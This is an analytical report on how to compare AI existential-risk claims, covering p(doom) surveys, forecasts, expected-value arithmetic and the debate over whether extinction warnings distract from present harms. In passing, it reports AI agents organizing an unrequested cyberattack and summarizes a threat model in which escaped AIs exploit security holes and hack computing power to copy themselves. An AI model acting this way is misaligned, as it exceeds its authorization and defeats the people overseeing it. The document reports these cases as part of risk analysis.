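This inference relies on two unstated premises. One is that a distant risk is not a risk at all, which is false because a catastrophe in 2090 would destroy nearly as much of humanity's future as one next year. The other, which is the real point of dispute, is that only a superintelligence could cause an existential catastrophe.

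El Louadi nearly makes this inference. Writing in November 2025, he found no example of sustained self-improvement by an AI in the sixty years since Good described the idea, and concluded that people should become more sceptical of near-term existential catastrophe. Some of his evidence is out of date. He wrote that no one had observed "autonomous strategic awareness" in AI, but eight months later hundreds of AI agents organized a cyberattack that no person had asked for.

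Even if he was right about superintelligence, he would still need to answer Karnofsky, Carlsmith and the misuse arguments to support his conclusion. His own list of harms that researchers can already observe includes the concentration of power in a few companies, which could lead to permanent tyranny without superintelligence.

The inference does hold against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument if "no existential risk" means "no such risk soon", because their argument cannot apply until someone builds a superintelligence.

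### What public demands would cover

People who call for limits on AI also have a particular kind of system in mind, and their proposals may not work against another kind. The table compares three prominent proposals.

| Demand | Misaligned superintelligence | Human-level AI in large numbers | Misuse of AI short of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Prohibits its development until certain conditions are met | Not covered, unless the copies together count as a superintelligence | Not covered |
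| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | Prepares tools for slowing the approach to it | Could delay the system, but not limit the number of copies | Covered only indirectly |
| Amodei's proposals (November 2026) | Slow the approach to it, with a government power to block dangerous models | Covered by testing, inspection and the power to block, but with no set limit on copies | Covered for the newest models |

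The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely. The AI Safety Newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed it, including five Nobel laureates.

This demand closely fits Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But if the danger came from human-level AI, a company could obey the ban and still run 300 million copies of an AGI. A regulator might argue that the copies together formed a superintelligence, since Bostrom's definition allows for a collective one. However, the company would have developed only a human-level system and then used it on a very large scale, so a ban on development might come too late.

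In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as a way to slow down if that ever becomes necessary.

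The letter is about AI that does AI research. Such AI might need only human-level ability in that one field, so governments could use the tools long before anyone built a superintelligence. But slowing research would not limit the use of existing models. A company could still run more copies of a model it already had, and a criminal could still misuse one.

Soares thinks the letter is too mild. It lists security measures among the things that extra time would allow, and he asks what good they would be against machines that can improve their own intelligence. That is a fair question about superintelligence, but Karnofsky's scenario depends on human-level AIs finding security holes and hidden servers, and good security could deny them both.

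Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, but proposes five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
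- Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and the government could block dangerous ones.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Companies might, for example, have to wait before using a much stronger model to develop its successors.
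- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advanced across the whole industry.

The first three would apply to a dangerous model whether or not it was superintelligent, and the tests for biology and cybersecurity address misuse directly. They would do less about older models or about copies that criminals ran on their own computers.

The waiting period, which keeps a new model out of AI research, is aimed at a runaway process that leads to superintelligence. Amodei has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, model how AI might speed up AI research and estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Anthropic's existing 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If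 the danger came from human-level AI, the wait would not stop millions of copies from doing work other than AI research.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably a deal with China, because he thinks nobody is a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligence. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate such a deal. Someone who mainly feared human-level systems could agree with him about superintelligence and still think a few months of testing worthwhile. The testers would be examining the dangerous system itself, not trying to predict how a far more intelligent one would behave.

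None of the three demands limits how many copies of a human-level AI may run at once, although that number is central to Karnofsky's argument. A limit would not be enough by itself. He warns that if people kept such systems scarce, a single escaped AI could rent or hack the plentiful computing power left over and use it to copy itself. Protecting against his scenario would also require secure data centres and some way of noticing who is renting large amounts of computing power, and why.

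## Comparing priorities with numbers

Someone who accepts several of these arguments still has to decide how much effort each danger deserves compared with the others and with ordinary harms. Expected value allows such comparisons. The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to compare because two estimates of "AI risk" can refer to different events.

### What "doom" means

People in the AI industry often give their "p(doom)", a personal guess at the probability of an AI disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Dario Amodei's 10–25% is the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Yoshua Bengio's 20%, from 2023, is the chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". Neither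 phrase mentions extinction, but *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes both in a passage that then discusses how to avoid extinction.

Deadlines and conditions vary too. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates of extinction risk from this autumn. Evan Hubinger's was above 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is the highest, but his overall estimate could be much lower. If he thought there was an even chance of a slowdown that removed the danger, it would be 35%.

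So there are three things to ask about any such figure: what outcome it covers, by when, and given what kind of AI.

### Surveys of researchers

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, which questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results. On one question, the median probability given for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 5%. This outcome is broader than extinction and close to existential catastrophe, and the question had no time limit.

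For another question, participants assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is a higher standard than AGI, though such machines need not far exceed human ability. The median estimate of the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run result, with extinction as the example, was again 5%.

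A third version covered only extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. This is one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome overall. Yet 51% of those who saw the narrower question put the probability at 10% or more, compared with 47% for the general one. The gap may be chance, since it is small and different people answered each version, but Grace and colleagues found that wording had large effects elsewhere in the survey.

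The choice between median and mean also matters. The general question had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers. If each respondent is equally likely to be right, an expected-value calculation should use the mean, which makes the risk about three times as large. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and the middle 90% of their answers ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The models were probably trained on published surveys, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

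Survey results depend as much on who answers as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience's median answer to a similar question at a public event at Harvard was in the 40–60% range, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not a typical sample.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 experts whether they agreed with various statements. Despite its title, the survey produced no estimate of the probability of doom. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are consistent, because someone who puts the risk at 1% might think it serious and still think most public estimates are too high.

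Field used "AGI" to mean AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. That definition is well above human level in research and doesn't specify ability in other areas, so the 42% who called AGI too far away to worry about might have answered differently about a human-level system. Field also describes the AI Impacts survey as a measure of "catastrophic outcomes", although the survey's questions were about extinction and comparable disasters.

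Some of the forecasts in these surveys are already out of date. The AI Impacts respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. Three years after the survey, Understanding AI reported that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's AI.

### Forecasts with exact definitions

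In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had separate questions about catastrophe and extinction. The 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The institute defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

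In a summary for the institute, Rose Hadshar reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. Whether the superforecasters rated AI or nuclear weapons the greater threat depended on the outcome. They thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI one, at 4%, but extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear weapons.

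Estimates also depend on which AI system is assumed. Superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but in a follow-up survey they raised it to 1% on the assumption that AGI would arrive by 2070. Experts raised their estimate from 2% to 6%.

Forecasters made their last updates in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on those questions. Their similar accuracy is no reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%, or the reverse. Skill at predicting the next three years also may not carry over to predictions about 2100.

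The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's answers from May and June this year. The median expert estimated a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate for an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by then was 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. A journalist could truthfully use any of these three numbers in a headline about the risk of AI disaster by 2050.

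In the panel's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. If organizations and governments took no further measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years. The threshold for "catastrophic" was much lower than the one behind the institute's figures, so these results sound far more alarming. An outcome counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

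| Source | Outcome | By when | Given what system | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, asked in 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | No limit | Future AI advances | 5% |
| Hadshar, asked in 2022 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Any AI | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| Hadshar, asked in 2022 | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | Any AI | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
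| Saeri and colleagues, asked in 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion lost, or comparable harm | 2030 | Any AI, with no new safeguards | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks (mean, not median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, asked in 2026 | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | Any AI | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, asked in 2026 | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress | Experts 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |

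Even assuming rapid progress, the 2026 experts gave a slightly lower chance of catastrophe by 2100 than the tournament's experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. These were different groups of people, so the comparison doesn't show that experts have become less worried. None of the 2026 forecasts in the table is about extinction, so the recent figures for that are mainly individual guesses like Hubinger's.

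Forecasts of when the system will arrive go out of date fastest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

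### Two programmes at the same cost

The following comparison is illustrative. Suppose two programmes each cost $100 million. Programme A is certain to save 10,000 lives, perhaps by preventing fatal errors in medical software. Programme B reduces the probability of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. With 8.3 billion people alive, B saves

8,300,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 83,000 expected lives.

By this measure, B does more than eight times as much good as A, even without counting anyone not yet born. But if the reduction is 1 in a million, B saves only 8,300 expected lives and A is better. The two programmes are equal when B's reduction is about 1 in 830,000. No experiment could tell a reduction of 1 in 100,000 from one of 1 in a million, so people have to rank the programmes using an estimate they can't test.

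In practice, people are more likely to guess what share of a risk a programme would remove, so the result depends on how large they think the risk is. Suppose B removes one ten-thousandth of the extinction risk from AI.

| Extinction risk from AI | B's expected lives saved | Better programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the bottom of Hubinger's range) | 83,000 | B |
| 3% (the tournament's AI experts) | 24,900 | B |
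| 0.38% (the tournament's superforecasters) | about 3,200 | A |

### Which way each confusion pushes

Treating a catastrophic risk as existential overstates the value of a programme that reduces it. If programme B's reduction of 1 in 100,000 applied to an event that would kill 50 people, roughly the threshold in California's SB 53, it would save 50 × 1/100,000 = 0.0005 expected lives. Mistaking that event for extinction would overstate B's value by a factor of 166 million.

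A milder error is easy to make with real figures. Someone who used the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe instead of their 0.38% for extinction would credit B with about 17,700 lives rather than 3,200, and B would appear to beat A. A fair calculation could still give B some credit for preventing disasters that fall short of extinction. If each killed 10% of humanity, the tournament's minimum for a catastrophe, this would add roughly 1,500 lives, too few for B to match A.

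The reverse mistake, treating an existential risk as merely catastrophic, makes prevention seem not worth the effort. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to rate severity from 1 to 5, and the top rating began at a million deaths, so a disaster that killed a million people and one that killed everyone would both score 5. An official who read the top rating as a million deaths would value B's reduction at 10 lives instead of 83,000.

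Such a scale is reasonable for comparing many varied harms, but Saeri and colleagues warn that harms at the same level may not be equivalent. They suggest, for example, that permanent authoritarian rule might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The money and death thresholds don't match either. American government agencies typically value preventing a death at $10 million or somewhat more, so $100 billion corresponds to about 10,000 deaths, yet it gets the same score as one million deaths. The three risks with the highest average severity all scored 3.49, but we can't tell from this whether they are equally bad.

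Confusing AGI with superintelligence mostly distorts the probability. Take some invented figures for the next decade:

- AGI arrives: 80%.
- If it does, it leads to superintelligence within the decade: 25%.
- Extinction, if there is superintelligence: 10%.
- Extinction, if there is only AGI: 0.5%.

The overall risk is 0.8 × 0.25 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5% = 2.3%. Someone who thinks AGI is already superintelligence would calculate 0.8 × 10% = 8%. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be no more dangerous than AGI would calculate 0.8 × 0.5% = 0.4%. The table applies each of these figures to a programme that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk.

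| How the person sees the systems | Estimated risk | Expected lives saved | Compared with A's 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As two different things | 2.3% | about 19,100 | Better |
| AGI is already superintelligence | 8% | 66,400 | Much better |
| Superintelligence is just more AGI | 0.4% | about 3,300 | Worse |

These confusions also lead people to fund the wrong remedies. People who think AGI is superintelligence may fund only alignment and neglect security measures that could work against human-level systems. Those who expect a superintelligence to be like a human-level system may rely on catching and correcting failures, which a superintelligence might not allow.

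Two errors can cancel out. A person who overestimates the probability of superintelligence but treats extinction as no worse than an industrial accident could arrive at a sensible budget by luck. Correcting only one of these errors would make the budget worse.

### Counting future generations

The calculation so far counts only people alive now. On that basis, extinction is ten times as bad as a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity, so confusing the two makes the answer wrong by a factor of ten. Including future generations makes the gap much wider, because humanity could recover from the smaller disaster.

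How much wider the gap is depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. In 2013 Bostrom assumed that at least 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ expected lives, a hundred times as many as a programme that saved a million people for certain. By that reasoning, almost any reduction in existential risk does more good than almost anything else.

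David Thorstad, whose doubts about an intelligence explosion apply here only indirectly, has a separate objection to these astronomical values. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) he argues that people who think existential risk is high should think reducing it is worth less than they suppose. Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the probability of extinction in each century. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

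v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v/r.

A programme that removes a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. It is therefore worth f × r × v/r = f × v, which doesn't depend on r. Even eliminating all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one century of human life, because the same risk returns in every later century.

The value becomes astronomical only if the risk falls steeply later, so that surviving this century means surviving for a very long time. Philosophers call this the "time of perils" hypothesis. The table applies it to B's original reduction of 1 in 100,000, counting each century as 8.3 billion lives.

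| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected centuries, counting this one | B's expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 415,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 8.3 million |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 830 million |

Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting such a fall are weak. Settling other planets, for example, would protect people from an asteroid but perhaps not from a hostile AI that could follow them. He has also criticized Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives, which depends on humanity surviving for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries. Even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires the average risk to stay below about two in a million per century, and no programme that acts only on this century's risk could achieve that. Falling birth rates could also leave far fewer people in each century than such estimates assume.

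One reply is that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance that later risk will be 0.01% per century and a 99% chance that it will be 20%. B is then worth about 0.01 × 830 million + 0.99 × 415,000, or 8.7 million lives, and nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case. The arithmetic is correct, but the astronomical value then depends on a small probability of an enormous benefit, and many people distrust that sort of reasoning.

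Thorstad's argument undermines the claim that existential risk outweighs everything else by so much that nobody needs to check the details. It doesn't change B's figure of 83,000 present lives, and even at 20% risk per century, extinction is still several times worse than the present death toll suggests.

### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that governments can justify spending much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters without counting the benefits to future generations. Shulman and Thornley use the same cost-benefit analysis that governments apply to road safety and pollution, which counts the lives of present citizens.

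They suggest that the United States could reduce the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade for no more than about $400 billion. If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly 330 million Americans, that reduction would save about 330,000 lives in expectation, at about $1.2 million each. American agencies routinely approve safety rules that cost several times as much per life saved.

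Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument is unusable in politics. If nearly all value lies in the far future, a government should impose extreme sacrifices on its present citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would reject this. They think a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one and be acceptable to voters.

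The 0.1 points is a judgment, as B's reduction was. If the true figure were ten times smaller, the cost would be about $12 million per life, close to what the agencies will pay. A programme can also pass a cost-benefit test without being the best use of the money. Programme A saves a life for $10,000, and if there were enough programmes like it, a government should pay for those before spending $1.2 million per life on anything. Shulman and Thornley compare the cost with what rich governments already spend, and by that standard their case is strong.

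It also makes the exact category of disaster less important. A disaster that killed most Americans would pass their test whether or not humanity eventually recovered. A country that counts only its present citizens therefore has good reason to prevent both global catastrophes and extinction. The distinction matters much more to people who also count future generations.

### Tractability and neglectedness

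Whether a risk is worth spending money on depends on more than its size. Charities and funders often consider three factors: how much good solving the problem would do, how much of it extra effort would solve (tractability), and how few resources already go to it (neglectedness).

Neglectedness matters because the first measures are usually the cheapest. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a risk reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000. If the world already spends $1 billion on it, another $100 million is about 0.14 of a doubling and saves roughly 114,000 expected lives. If the world already spends $100 billion on the same risk, with the same tractability, another $100 million saves about 1,200 expected lives, far fewer than programme A does.

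The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned in this way. The superforecasters thought AI less likely than nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe, but they gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 among the risks. When they imagined distributing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these risks, their final answers put nuclear risk first. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded given what others were already spending. That was in 2022, so a funder today would need to check whether it is still true.

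Tractability is harder to judge. If nothing can be done about a risk, its size shouldn't affect where the money goes. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to imagine that organizations and governments adopted practical, cost-effective safeguards. In that scenario, the number of risks the experts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm. But all 24 risks stayed above 5%.

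The experts thought modest measures would help with most risks but solve none of them. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concludes from the same results that much stronger controls are necessary, because a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under most risk-management frameworks. That conclusion needs some care, since a 10% chance of losing $100 billion is much easier to tolerate than a 10% chance of losing a million lives.

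Neglect can also be a warning sign. People may have overlooked the problem, or they may have looked into it and found nothing useful to do. A small pilot project can help show which is true, and part of its value is the evidence it provides about how much good the next $100 million would do.

### Measures that reduce both kinds of harm

Comparing A with B assumes that each programme reduces only one kind of risk. Suppose programme C, at the same cost, secures hospitals and power grids against AI-driven attacks. It is certain to save 6,000 lives, and it also reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in a million because a hostile AI would find those systems harder to seize. C saves 6,000 + 8,300 = 14,300 expected lives. That is more than A saves, although neither of C's benefits would exceed A's on its own.

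C is worth less than B if B's reduction really is 1 in 100,000, but C's value depends much less on a number nobody can measure. If neither turned out to have any effect on extinction, C would still have saved 6,000 people and B would have saved no one. Secure data centres, incident reporting, independent testing and better defences against pandemics are somewhat like C, because they address harms that could happen next year as well as much larger ones.

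In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues argue for balancing effort across all classes of risk. They asked 120 AI experts and 400 American voters to separately rate the likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks. Both groups thought existential risks were less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging. Separate ratings are useful because they show whether people disagree about a disaster's likelihood, which calls for evidence about its causes, or about its impact, which calls for evidence about its effects.

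The policy they recommend may well reassure most people. But the ratings don't show whether a balanced budget would prevent the most harm, because they don't cover what each measure costs or achieves. A funder looking for measures like C should also check that they don't work against each other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued, for example, that some alignment techniques might make misuse easier.

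### Reasons not to rank by expected value alone

Expected value adds up benefits regardless of who receives them. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered AI users and the public the most vulnerable to AI's harms, and developers and governments the most responsible for preventing them. If a company's hiring software rejects people because of their race, fairness requires the company to give them a remedy. It can't refuse on the ground that the same money would save more expected lives in a biosecurity laboratory, because the applicants have a claim against that company in particular.

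Rights limit the calculation in a similar way. If a government could reduce extinction risk by 1 in a million by imprisoning researchers without trial, it would save 8,300 expected lives, but most people would still think the imprisonment was wrong. Many moral theories treat such rights as constraints that an expected benefit can't outweigh, at least unless it is very large. These constraints matter more when the calculation includes future generations, because the expected benefit then becomes large enough to justify almost anything if nothing else counts.

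A different objection is that we should distrust tiny probabilities. Bostrom has described an unarmed mugger who asks a philosopher for his wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. However unlikely the mugger is to keep his promise, he can name a reward so big that handing over the wallet has the highest expected value. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with this reasoning. Some would ignore probabilities below a certain level, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and many small risks that each fall below it could be serious together.

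Programme B is much less extreme than the mugger's offer. People wear seat belts on trips where the chance of a fatal crash is far below 1 in 100,000, and this isn't considered fanatical. If Hubinger is right, the danger itself is not improbable, and only the difference one programme makes is small, like one voter's effect on an election.

A better reason for caution is that the programme that looks best tends to be one whose benefit has been overestimated. Suppose 100 proposals would each reduce extinction risk by 1 in a million, but the estimates are wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction. The highest estimate will probably be nearly 1 in 100,000, and a funder who accepts it will prefer that proposal to Programme A. The funder should expect the highest estimate to be too high, and reduce it more when the evidence for it is weak. Programme A's estimate would need a much smaller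 correction, because people can count how many it saved.

B might also do harm. A safety project could help a careless company build dangerous systems sooner, or persuade a government that the problem is under control. If B has a 55% chance of lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and a 45% chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only 1 in a million. B then saves 8,300 lives in expectation, fewer than A.

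## Testing the claim that existential risk distracts from present harms

Warnings about existential risk may draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. Expected-value comparisons usually leave out this possible downside, which critics have raised since at least 2023 and raised again in September 2026. The claim is partly factual, so it can be tested with evidence.

### The claim from 2023 to 2026

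In May 2023, leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The best-known reply was a Nature editorial the next month, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the image of an all-powerful AI makes countries compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Swoboda and colleagues report that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru took a similar view that month, seeing the existential threat as a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

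Some people who warned of extinction did rank present harms far below it. In 2023, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance. He replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva, 2026, *Whose Safety?*).

The claim took different forms in autumn 2026. Marcus thinks a decade of "doomer" talk has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists invest billions more whenever someone says AI will kill everyone. *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) appeared after Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk had all called for a slowdown. Lennard argues that, whatever the three believe, talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms, and that it came just as opposition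 to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, makes the mildest version of the claim. He told Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but complained that this worry leaves no room for other subjects, such as policies to encourage companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

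### Three claims in one

These critics are making at least three claims, any of which could be true without the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Individuals worry less about present harms | People who see warnings about extinction, chosen at random, become less concerned about bias or job loss than people who don't see them |
| Institutions shift money, staff and laws | Funders, universities or legislatures that take up existential risk do less about present harms than similar ones that don't |
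| AI companies benefit | After prominent warnings, investment rises or regulation weakens by more than other news about AI would explain |

The claim about institutions is the hardest to test because it depends on what they would have done otherwise. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million a year on present harms from AI, then becomes interested in existential risk. A few years later, it spends $12 million a year on present harms and $18 million on existential risk. Spending on present harms has risen, but its share of the budget has fallen from 100% to 40%. Funding existential risk has drawn $8 million a year away from present harms if the foundation would otherwise have spent $20 million on them, but nothing if it would have spent $12 million anyway.

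The word "distraction" also implies that the attention went to the wrong place. If extinction is as likely as Evan Hubinger thinks, moving some money from other problems could be sensible. Budget data can show that money moved, but not that moving it was a mistake.

### What headlines do to people's worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the first claim with three online experiments in 2024. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in Study 1, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in Study 2, and 4,800 Americans in Study 3.

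Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the three sets would differ in topic but not in style.

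In Study 1, participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes or be capable of causing them, which the researchers call "capability". The researchers later suspected that this question mixed up probability and severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In Study 3, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

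Each β in the table is the estimated change in the average rating from reading the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value, in brackets, is the probability of a result at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if the adjusted p-value is below 0.05.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
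|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, and in Study 1 they increased it. Study 3 also used ten-point scales for capability. On those scales, ratings for existential harm rose by 0.31, but the increase was no longer significant after adjustment, and there was no clear effect for immediate harm.

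The exception is Study 2, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that only just missed statistical significance. The drop did not recur in Study 3, which was larger. The unadjusted p-value of 0.45 in Study 3 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely. The Study 2 result was therefore probably due to chance. But Study 3 included no British participants, so its results can't rule out that British readers react differently.

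In every group in Study 3, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally, which is strange because existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps a ten-point scale is too limited to show how much worse extinction would be.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or job loss, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. By 2024 the control group had already lived through a year of heavy coverage of extinction warnings, so the experiments measured the effect of reading slightly more of it.

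The experiments also can't settle the claim about institutions. Participants can rate both kinds of harm highly, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. Lobbyists, donors and officials also influence budgets and laws, whatever the public thinks.

### Which messages move the public

Campaigners have tested whether warnings about extinction can compete for public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages.

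Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last of the six overall, behind weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

If warnings about extinction do worse than warnings about jobs when people see them side by side, they seem unlikely to distract most people from jobs. But the method only ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people. The survey also took place almost a year before Jacob Coxon's resignation put extinction on the evening news.

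Trippenbach and colleagues have an interest in the subject, since two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public to demand policies against AI risks. Their paper counts extinction among those risks. A campaign also has good reason to find out what works. But three messages per theme are a small sample of what could be said. One unpopular message about an AI therapist, for example, sharply lowered the average for mental health.

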